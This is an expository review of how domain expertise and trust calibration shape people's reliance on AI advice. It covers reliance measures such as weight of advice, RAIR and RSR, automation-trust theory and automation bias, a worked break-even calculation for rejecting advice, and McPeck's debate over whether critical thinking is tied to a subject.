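# Domain expertise and trust calibration in reliance on AI advice

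## Trust, reliance and expertise: the terms and the measures

People now take advice from AI systems on subjects including sepsis and share prices. Some of the advice is wrong, so they have to decide each time whether to follow it. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. People who know the subject might calibrate better because they can spot a bad answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this in many ways, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they use "trust" and "expertise" to mean different things.

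Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced such a decision a few years ago. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to give them. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He refused because her kidneys could not handle that much fluid, and it might have ended up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. (In the Associated Press account, published by Euronews as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), she got a slow infusion of fluids.) Neither account reports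 whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct even if the treatment was wrong for her.

Following the alert could have killed this patient, but ignoring sepsis alerts can also be fatal. A cohort study covered in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found that in-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias, because staff probably respond faster to patients who are plainly ill, or on shifts with enough people, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of ignoring an alert. Someone still has to sort the alerts, and in the hospital system studied in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received them and decided which ones a physician should hear about. They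 passed on about 55%, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person being advised could be harmed. This definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, which much of this literature cites, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. An observer can see reliance directly but has to ask about trust or infer it.

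More trust usually brings more reliance, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust her adviser but follows the advice because she decides it is still her best option. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice because she concludes it is wrong.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students and found both trust without reliance and reliance without trust. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, and they used AI constantly even though they distrusted it. One student called AI terrible at maths but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Self-reports from eight people can establish that trust and reliance sometimes diverge, but not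 how often.

Trust questionnaires only partly predict whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated with following the advice at r = .425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the remaining variation may come from combining different kinds of trust in one score. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment with 240 people on investment advice, those who reported more investment experience rated the AI higher on moral trust (5.46 against 4.75) but moved less towards its recommendations. Experienced investors can believe an AI is well-meaning and still prefer their own estimates. This is consistent with *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, in which trust in the system's competence was the only kind that predicted reliance, and the effect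 was only just significant (p = .040).

So a trust questionnaire is a poor measure of what people do with advice, and an even poorer measure of whether they use it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw this conclusion from their review of the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do, can lead to misuse. Too little trust can lead to disuse, which is the rejection of help that would have improved the result. The ultimate aim is to find out whether reliance is appropriate, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

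Nobody can do that perfectly, and how well anyone can do it depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all the errors are random, case-by-case judgement is useless, and the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than you on average and never follow it if it is worse. Knowledge of the subject can help only when there is something to notice, as there was in Hart's patient.

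### What studies mean by expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge of, and practised skill in, the subject the advice is about. Hart's knowledge of what a large dose of fluid does to someone whose kidneys have failed is an example. Domain expertise doesn't require familiarity with the software. AI literacy is knowledge of the AI system, such as how a sepsis model arrives at its alerts and on which patients it tends to go wrong. A data scientist may have it without being able to treat anyone. Long and Magerko's definition, which *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) cites, is wider and includes the ability to communicate and collaborate with AI systems. Perceived expertise is how expert a person believes they are. A nurse in her first month may rate her own expertise more highly than a veteran does.

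Studies often report on one of these under the name of another. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) states openly that it measures perceived expertise throughout. In the survey for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people reported how much they had studied physics, logic, probability theory, ethics and public policy, on a scale from "none" to "advanced". Self-reported education is probably a closer measure of real knowledge than self-rated ability, but it does not test that knowledge.

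*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) has the most awkward measure of expertise. Its "in-domain expertise" score combines 28 answers, four for each of seven skills: years of experience, how often the person exercises the skill without AI, how confident they are in it, and how often they use AI for it. The score correlates at 0.48 with trust in delegating work to AI, but this doesn't establish that experts trust AI more. A quarter of the items measure how often people already use AI, and frequent users presumably trust it more than people who avoid it, so those items may account for some of the correlation.

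Self-ratings are also an unreliable measure of AI literacy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on eight statements. One of these, that they always comply with ethical principles when using AI, concerns conduct rather than knowledge of how AI fails. The researchers excluded one item that did not fit with the rest. The average was then 5.17, and only 38 participants scored below 5. The sample may have been unusually well informed, or participants may have overrated themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, cites a workplace assessment in which realistic tasks revealed applied skill that generic tests had missed.

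AI literacy does not necessarily make people more sceptical. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the more literate participants relied on the AI more (β = .176, p = .008). How AI literacy combines with knowledge of the subject is largely unknown. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) notes that, depending on the task, each might make up for a lack of the other, or strengthen or weaken the other's effect.

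### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The names for these in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), with the more common terms for the two errors in brackets.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (under-reliance) |
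| **Advice is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective override |

Researchers do not use the same terms consistently. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues use "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, which most other researchers would simply count as a success.

Counting correct final answers does not separate the four outcomes. If a system is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts all its advice scores 90% without judging any of it. Mishra and colleagues point out that accuracy can improve because people accept good advice more often or because they get better at telling good advice from bad, and the accuracy figure is the same either way.

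### Measuring reliance

Most experiments therefore use a design taken from research on human advisers. The participant sees a case and answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. The experimenter compares the participant's two answers.

For numerical answers the standard measure is weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

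Suppose you guess that a used car is worth $10,000, the AI says $20,000, and you settle on $15,000. Your weight of advice is the $5,000 you moved divided by the $10,000 gap between your guess and the AI's, or 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives 0, adopting its figure gives 1, and moving away from it gives a negative number. Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, so a move away from the advice gives the same value as an equal move towards it. If the advice equals your first guess, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

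Weight of advice measures how far you moved toward the advice, but not whether you should have. Yours is 0.5 whatever the car is worth. If it is worth $19,000, your shift cut your error from $9,000 to $4,000, but if it is worth $11,000, the same shift raised your error from $1,000 to $4,000.

Schemmer and colleagues devised two measures of reliance that take into account whether the person or the AI was right. They work for answers that are either correct or incorrect.

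Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it's impossible to tell whether the person was following the AI's judgement or their own.

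An invented example shows what the pair adds. Two nurses, Anna and Ben, each judge whether 40 patients have sepsis, with help from an AI that is right on 24 of them. Working alone, each nurse is also right on 24. Each nurse's initial answers match the AI's on 20 patients (14 right, 6 wrong), and the nurse keeps them. On the other 20 they disagree, with the AI right on 10 and the nurse right on 10. Each nurse switches to the AI's answer on 10 of these 20 patients, but Anna and Ben choose different sets of 10.

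| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Switched when the AI was right | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| RAIR | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| RSR | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Final answer correct | 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Both agree with the AI 75% of the time. Anna gets 80% correct, which is better than either she or the AI could do alone and so meets Schemmer and colleagues' stricter definition of appropriate reliance. Ben gets 50% correct and would have done better without the AI.

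RAIR and RSR need to be read together. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and the group that saw the AI's verdicts without explanations had an RSR of 71.9% and a RAIR of 29.6%. This group therefore gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time. They changed their minds about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. This suggests that the high RSR mostly reflects a reluctance to change answers, rather than an ability to recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it.

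The experimenter can see none of this without recording the first answer. From final answers alone, Ben would have appeared to accept correct advice in 17 of 24 cases, a respectable 71%, though in 14 of the 17 he had already reached that answer himself. Campagner and colleagues argue that such measures, which many studies have presented as measures of trust or reliance, capture only agreement. They also make it harder to assign responsibility when a nurse and an AI are both wrong, because they don't show whether the AI's advice led her to abandon a correct judgement or she would have erred anyway.

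The design fits experts less well than novices. If a specialist gets 38 of 40 cases right on her own, at most two are left for calculating RAIR, so her score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Those cases are also presumably hard, while a novice's RAIR covers both easy and hard cases. A lower score for the specialist would therefore not show that she is more stubborn than the novice.

Outside the laboratory, advice also often arrives before the person has formed an answer. The sepsis alert reached Hart before he had examined the patient, so he had no first answer to compare with his last, and neither RAIR nor RSR would apply to him. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used the answer-first design. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, and only two recruited people with experience of the domain or of AI.

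## Theory of trust: how distrust leads to disuse and overtrust to misuse

Psychologists developed the theory of trust in machines by studying people who ran industrial plants, flew aircraft and steered ships. These operators had to decide whether to leave a task to an automatic controller or do it by hand, much as a nurse decides whether to act on an alert.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its automated navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned. By Lee and See's account, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, some operators distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

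Distrust of this kind can come from skill. Zuboff quotes a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerisation took him away from these cues. Much of his knowledge depended on being near the boiler. An expert may distrust a system because it removes the evidence they know how to interpret, even if the system performs well.

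### Trust and self-confidence

In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir argued that trust in machines develops much as trust between people does. She drew on research into couples, who first learn to predict each other, then to depend on each other, and finally to have faith in each other. A later experiment by Muir and Neville Moray found the opposite order, with faith coming first. Lee and See explain that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work, so they had a reason to believe in its purpose but no record from which to predict its behaviour. Lee and See conclude that people base trust on whatever information they have, in the order they get it.

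Lee and Moray studied how trust changes from one trial to the next. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. When the researchers introduced faults, trust fell over several trials and took time to recover. The effect of a fault was largest immediately and then faded roughly exponentially.

To explain when operators switched to manual control, Lee and Moray also needed to know how confident the operators were in themselves. By 1994, their rule was that operators choose the automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a model combining trust, self-confidence, and each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much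 operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Because the model included that preference, trust and self-confidence explain less than this on their own.

Skill usually brings confidence, so the rule implies that experts will tend to take over from automation whether or not it is any good. This does no harm if they are better than the machine, but people are poor judges of that. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the researchers had modelled the system on the participants' own behaviour and it performed exactly as well as they did.

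Confidence doesn't always come from skill. When Victor Riley compared students with pilots, the students were more self-confident, tended to distrust the automation, and handed fewer tasks to it. Lee and See report that the pilots relied on it more because they were used to working with automation. If so, their flying skill may have had little to do with it.

Another study compared drivers using a navigation aid in a familiar city with drivers using it in an unfamiliar one. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in the familiar city, where drivers were more confident. Lee and See present this as an effect of self-confidence, but drivers who know the streets can also recognise a wrong turn that a stranger might miss. The result fits both explanations, but only the second would mean that local knowledge helps drivers tell good directions from bad.

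### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Later researchers took the terms misuse and disuse from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which also defines use and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the system badly or make biased decisions. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever work remains.

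False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the fault occurs. Suppose an engine has a fault on 10 of every 10,000 checks. An alarm detects all 10, but it also goes off on 1% of the checks where there is no fault, or about 100 times. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, although the manufacturer can truthfully call the device 99% accurate. Operators may understandably learn to ignore it, but they will then miss the real faults too.

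Abuse can cause misuse in the same way. Lee and See describe experiments in which people whose only job was to watch an automated system caught almost all its failures. People who also had other tasks caught far fewer when the system was highly reliable. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the multitask experiment with highly experienced pilots and with rare failures. A manager who adds other duties to the job of monitoring a reliable system should therefore expect missed failures, even from experienced staff.

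### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See name several ways a person's trust can fail to match a system. To tell them apart, suppose an AI tool reads X-rays and correctly judges 95% of fractures and 65% of tumours. For a radiologist who sees equal numbers of each, the tool is right 80% of the time.

The radiologist's trust is well calibrated overall if she expects the tool to be right 80% of the time. She overtrusts it if she expects 95%, and distrusts it, in Lee and See's sense, if she expects 60%.

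Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If she expects the tool to be 81% accurate on fractures and 79% on tumours, she has noticed that it is better on fractures, but her trust has low resolution because the actual difference is 30 points.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that is better at fractures than tumours. If her trust has low functional specificity, she trusts the tool equally on both, too little on fractures and too much on tumours. If her trust has low temporal specificity, it doesn't change when a new scanner makes the tool worse for a week.

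A radiologist whose trust is well calibrated on average can therefore still make bad decisions about individual cases. Average calibration lets her judge whether the tool is worth having, but to decide when to overrule it she needs resolution and specificity, which require knowing what makes one X-ray harder to read than another.

Lee and See also identify three bases of trust. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The radiologist might know that the tool got last month's fractures right (performance), that it compares each image with thousands of labelled ones (process), and that its makers intended it for adults (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. If she knows only that the tool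 has a good record, a run of errors can destroy her trust, but if she also understands its method, she may see why the errors happened.

Domain expertise and AI literacy inform different bases of trust. A radiologist can judge a tool's performance because she can check whether its past answers were right, which a patient cannot do. She would need AI literacy to judge the tool's process.

People seldom weigh this evidence deliberately. Lee and See argue that trust also comes from analogy, as when people trust an engineer because of the profession's training and regulation, and above all from feeling. Things unrelated to accuracy can therefore affect trust. In the studies they review, people found a research article more trustworthy when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See advise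 designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may be less than people have now.

### How distrust and overtrust sustain themselves

People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they learn little about how good it is. Their distrust can then outlast the fault that caused it. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop in which trust affects reliance, reliance affects what people learn, and what they learn affects trust.

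How strongly reliance affects later trust depends on what a person can see of the system's performance without relying on it. A display that marks possible targets shows its suggestions whether or not anyone acts on them, but people can see how well an automatic pump controller works only while it is running the pump. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust does not fully recover when a controller becomes more reliable. Advice from an AI is more like the display, provided that people keep asking for it. Unlike someone who has stopped asking, a person who reads the advice and rejects it can still find out later whether it was right, and an expert may be able to tell at once.

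Because of the loop, small differences at the start can grow. Suppose two operators have almost the same initial trust, but one has barely enough to switch the automation on and the other has slightly too little. The first sees it work and trusts it more, while the second's trust may decline. First impressions also last, and in one study people trusted and relied on automation less because of its unreliable start, though it later improved. People who expect perfection may abandon a system when they see it make mistakes.

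Overtrust can also sustain itself. People monitor a highly trusted system less, so they miss some of its faults, and their trust keeps growing because they have not seen the evidence against it. Consistent with this, operators in Lee's fourth experiment monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Distrust also made them more likely to take over, which left less of the automation's work to observe.

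How much a fault reduces trust depends as much on whether people can predict it as on its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can learn to work around a constant error, and they will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. The level of reliability below which trust collapses varies with the system and setting, and different studies have put it at 90%, 70% and 60%.

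### Automation bias

According to this theory, people rely too much because they trust too much. Research in aviation suggested another cause, automation bias, which Mosier, Skitka and Heers define as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

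Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

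The aid gave no instruction for 6 of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that had no instruction, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of them. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all 6. They could have avoided these mistakes without knowing anything about flying, because the right answer was in another corner of the same screen.

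After the flights, they estimated that the aid had notified them of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Their trust may have been higher earlier, before they had seen the aid fail. But by the end they trusted it too little, even though they had relied on it when they shouldn't have. Following a prompt is less work than checking a gauge, especially while tracking a moving target, so people can misuse a system that they don't overtrust.

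More recent definitions often leave out the mental process. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This includes people who examine wrong advice carefully and are persuaded by it, whom Mosier and colleagues' definition would exclude. The difference matters for expertise because knowledge could help people only if they examine the advice.

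The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This may understate how much changing the work itself can help. In an experiment described by Lee and See, returning a monitoring task to people for ten minutes substantially improved how well they later detected automation failures. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots check more by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the same data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

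The aid helped Skitka's students overall, even though it misled them on some events. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A student who simply followed the aid on every event would have scored 88. Students with the aid responded correctly to between 5 and 6 of the 12 events it got wrong, but incorrectly to about 5 of the 88 it got right, so using their own judgement raised their score by less than one point.

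### When it pays to reject advice

Trust determines how often a person accepts advice overall, while knowledge of the subject helps them accept right advice more often than wrong advice. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the gap between those two acceptance rates must be before a person does better by judging the advice than by accepting all of it.

- p is the AI's accuracy, the share of its advice that is right.
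- d is the share of the wrong advice that the person rejects.
- f is the share of the right advice that the person rejects.
- q is the chance that the person's own answer is right after they reject wrong advice.

Someone who accepts everything is right whenever the AI is right, so their accuracy is p. Someone who rejects selectively is right when they accept right advice, which happens in p(1 − f) of cases, and when they reject wrong advice and find the right answer themselves, which happens in (1 − p)dq of cases:

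Accuracy with selective rejection = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dq

Subtracting p gives the difference that selective rejection makes, (1 − p)dq − pf. It is therefore better than accepting everything only if

(1 − p)dq > pf

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which they replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. The two sides are equal when p = dq / (dq + f).

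Suppose a person rejects 60% of wrong advice (d = 0.6) and 10% of right advice (f = 0.1). When they reject wrong advice, their own answer is right 75% of the time (q = 0.75). Their break-even is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

| AI's accuracy (p) | Errors repaired, (1 − p)dq | Right answers spoiled, pf | Person's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
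| 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.855 |
| 0.95 | 0.0225 | 0.095 | 0.8775 |

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, this person's judgement raises accuracy by one percentage point. With one that is right 95% of the time, it lowers accuracy by more than seven points. The person is equally skilled in both cases, but the better AI gives them fewer errors to correct and more right advice to reject by mistake. To avoid lowering accuracy with the better AI, they would have to reject no more than about 2.4% of its right advice, assuming they got no better at spotting errors.

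If a person can't tell right advice from wrong, they reject both equally often, so d = f. Dividing both sides of the inequality by d leaves (1 − p)q > p. Since q cannot exceed 1, this can't hold when p is above one half, so the person is most accurate when they accept all the advice. Suppose q is 0.75 and such a person, knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time, rejects 20% of its advice at random. Their trust is perfectly calibrated, but their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 67%, compared with 80% if they had accepted everything.

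General suspicion doesn't help much either. If the person in the table rejects 20 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice, d rises to 0.8 and f to 0.3. They catch more of the AI's errors, but if the AI is right 80% of the time, their accuracy falls from 81% to 68%. Self-confidence could have the same effect on experts if it makes them more willing to overrule the AI but no better at judging when to do so.

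The calculation assumes that each question has only one right answer, so that anyone who rejects right advice ends up wrong, and that checking advice takes no time or effort. It also assumes that d, f and q stay the same as the AI improves. That is doubtful, because the errors that remain in a very accurate system are probably harder to spot, which would lower d. The break-even would then fall, and accepting everything would become the better policy sooner.

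Finally, it assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on a case the AI got wrong does five times as much harm as an error on a case it got right, then at p = 0.95 the repaired errors count for 5 × 0.0225, or 0.1125, which is more than the 0.095 lost. Selective rejection is then worthwhile again, even though the person makes more mistakes. A nurse may be right to question a very accurate system if following its rare bad advice could fill a patient's lungs with fluid. The same reasoning favours accepting more advice where ignoring good advice is the deadlier mistake, as it can be with sepsis.

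## Philosophy of critical thinking: McPeck's claim that it needs a subject

A person improves on the advice of a fairly accurate AI only if they reject wrong advice much more often than right advice. They might learn to do this by studying the subject of the advice, or by taking a course in critical thinking, which teaches students to find the conclusion of an argument on any subject, look for unstated assumptions and ask whether the evidence supports the claim. The Canadian philosopher John McPeck attacked such courses in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981). He argued that there is no general skill for them to teach, and that people learn to think critically about a subject by learning the subject.

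McPeck defined critical thinking as the propensity and skill to "engage in an activity with reflective scepticism". A critical thinker in this sense can tell which claims deserve doubt, and McPeck thought that this requires knowledge of the subject. Weddle, reviewing McPeck's book in *McPeck's Critical Thinking and Education*, objects that a chemist who doubted her well-proven routine tests would seem odd rather than critical. The word "reflective" probably answers this objection, because a chemist who understands her tests knows that they seldom need questioning. Harvey Siegel's objection in *Educating Reason* (1988) is harder to answer. Scepticism is reflective only if the sceptic has good reasons for it, so the definition depends on an account of good reasons, and some good reasons might be the same in every subject.

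*Critical Thinking in the Armchair, the Classroom, and the Lab* illustrates McPeck's view with an example he did not use, an argument about the MX, a nuclear missile that the United States was developing in the early 1980s. The argument is that the country should build the missile because it will intimidate the Russians and make nuclear war less likely, the country has the money and technology to build it, and reducing the risk of nuclear war is paramount. A logic teacher will find little wrong with this reasoning. The conclusion depends on whether the missile would make war less likely, and to judge that you need to know what it does, how it fits with the weapons already in place and how Soviet leaders would react.

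McPeck thought that most errors of judgement come from information that is missing, unreliable or misunderstood. He put the share at 98%, while joking about his own statistics. Robert Ennis, the American philosopher whose work on general critical thinking was McPeck's main target, replied that this was a matter for research. Such research would be hard to do, because nobody has a representative sample of human errors, and what looks like a factual mistake may come from bad reasoning at an earlier step.

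McPeck's case does not depend on the 98% figure, because he had a conceptual argument about what "thinking" means, an epistemological one about what counts as a good reason, and an empirical one about whether reasoning skills transfer from one subject to another.

### The conceptual argument

Thinking is always thinking about something, and nobody can think about everything in general. McPeck concluded that "I teach critical thinking" doesn't name a skill until the teacher says what the thinking is about. Weddle illustrates this with "She plays the piano sensitively", where "sensitively" describes nothing without the piano playing.

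Paul (1985), in *McPeck's Mistakes*, pointed out that writing and speaking are also always about something. Composition teachers still teach writing in general, and few people would call their courses nonsense. Siegel's parallel was cycling. Every ride is on a particular bicycle, but a person who has learned to cycle can ride others. Siegel thought McPeck had confused an activity with its individual instances.

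These parallels show that McPeck's conclusion does not follow from his premise, but not that thinking resembles writing or cycling. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, McPeck compares general reasoning ability to being "generally speedy". We don't credit people with a single skill of speed, because someone can run fast and type slowly. But speed is always speed at something, just as cycling is always on some bicycle. So we can't tell from an activity's need for an object whether it is one skill, like cycling, or a loose collection of skills, like speed.

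McPeck's argument also uses X in two senses. Adler (1991), in *Critical Thinking, A Deflated Defense*, grants that thinking needs an object but says the object can be anything. A person might think about the Morning Star, their daughter, the budget deficit and a headache in one morning, and these do not make up a subject. McPeck's conclusion requires X to be something like a discipline, which does not follow from the truism that thinking needs an object. McPeck repeated the argument in *Teaching Critical Thinking* (1990), where he again moved from thinking about "some kind of X" to thinking within particular subjects or activities.

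McPeck had a better argument against the tests that are supposed to measure critical thinking. Their designers list abilities such as recognising assumptions and evaluating evidence. McPeck replied that these phrases describe achievements, and that you can't tell from an achievement which ability produced it. If you hear that a man reached the summit of a mountain, you don't know whether he climbed or came by helicopter. A nurse who spots the unstated assumption in a treatment plan and a lawyer who spots one in a contract have both recognised an assumption, but they may have used different abilities. McPeck concluded that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a single ability exists.

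Adler accepts that nobody has shown critical thinking to be a single skill, but denies that critical thinking courses need it to be one. A course is worth teaching if its content is intellectually respectable and general, and if students gain more in their other work than they lose by giving up something else to take it. A course that teaches a collection of small skills could achieve that. For example, a teacher can show students how to tell a reason from a conclusion without believing that this skill is part of some larger faculty.

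### Three versions of the claim

*Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (Ennis, 1989) separates three claims that people had been confusing with one another. The domain version, a claim about learning, is that people need background knowledge to think critically in a domain, and that skills learned in one domain seldom carry over to another unless students practise them in several domains and their teachers aim at transfer. The epistemological version is that what counts as a good reason differs between fields. The conceptual version is McPeck's claim that general critical thinking makes no sense.

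Ennis accepted that background knowledge is essential but rejected the conceptual version. He also complained that the key words, "domain", "field" and "subject", were too vague for anyone to test the claims properly. In the case of Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid, the subject he needed to know could be medicine, nursing or the care of people with kidney failure. If it is medicine, a dermatologist counts as an expert on dialysis. If it is as narrow as fluids for dialysis patients, almost everything a nurse learns must transfer from one subject to another, so transfer cannot be as rare as McPeck supposed.

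### The epistemological argument

McPeck borrowed the term "warrant" from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to mean a rule that entitles someone to move from evidence to a conclusion. He held that each field has its own warrants. A film critic and a particle physicist both draw conclusions from what they observe, but the physicist's rules would not help the critic, so a student who wants to reason well about films should study films.

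Weddle complains that the book contains no examples of such warrants, and supplies one from comparative anatomy. Beginners tend to think that the eyes of molluscs and mammals are closely related because they look alike, though the evolutionary connection is remote. A critical thinking teacher can tell them to check whether two things are similar in the relevant respects. That is good advice, but they can learn which respects are relevant only by studying a lot of anatomy.

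Other standards do cross between fields. Suppose clinical psychologists report, without a control group, that patients improved after a new therapy. Someone from another science can object that the patients might have improved anyway. Weddle argues that if every warrant belonged to a single field, this objection would not count, since it comes from outside psychology. Siegel likewise held that some principles for assessing reasons apply everywhere and others only in one field, and that a critical thinker needs both.

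Weddle's other example, a drug-smuggling case that the California Supreme Court decided in 1982, is less convincing. A trained dog had sniffed passengers' luggage at an airport. The majority found no breach of privacy, reasoning that a smell escaping from a suitcase is like a fluid leaking from a container. Weddle grants that only a lawyer would know which earlier decisions mattered, but holds that anyone can test the comparison. Anyone can notice that people can see a leak but need a trained dog to find the drugs. But whether that difference matters to a constitutional right is a legal question, and the judges disagreed about the case.

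Paul's main objection was that important questions span several fields. Alcoholism can be a disease, a crime, a moral failing or an escape from distress, and no specialist has the authority to decide which. When Paul argued with an acquaintance about the American invasion of Grenada, they were soon discussing international law, the history of the CIA, the reliability of the news media and whether democracy requires elections. Paul argued that, on McPeck's view, people would have to suspend judgement or defer to experts on nearly everything, without knowing which experts to defer to.

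McPeck gave a partial answer in his 1981 book. He wrote that common knowledge supports only common criticism, which is usually obvious to everyone, and that people need information about the subject when common sense is not enough. Paul's examples fit this view better than Paul acknowledged. A person who weighs the legal case for an invasion against the historical one still has to know some law and some history. But the weighing is a further task that belongs to neither field, and McPeck said little about how anyone learns to do it.

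By 1990 McPeck was describing the disciplines, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's terms, as different language games with their own forms of life. He suggested that his critics misunderstood him because they worked within a different philosophical framework, in which words like "warrant" had no equivalent meaning. Adler objects that this defence would work against any criticism, since the critic can always be accused of meaning something else. Adler also doubts that outsiders need to share a form of life before they can criticise it. For example, a person can condemn the leaders of a religious sect for encouraging their followers to murder a novelist without knowing the sect's theology.

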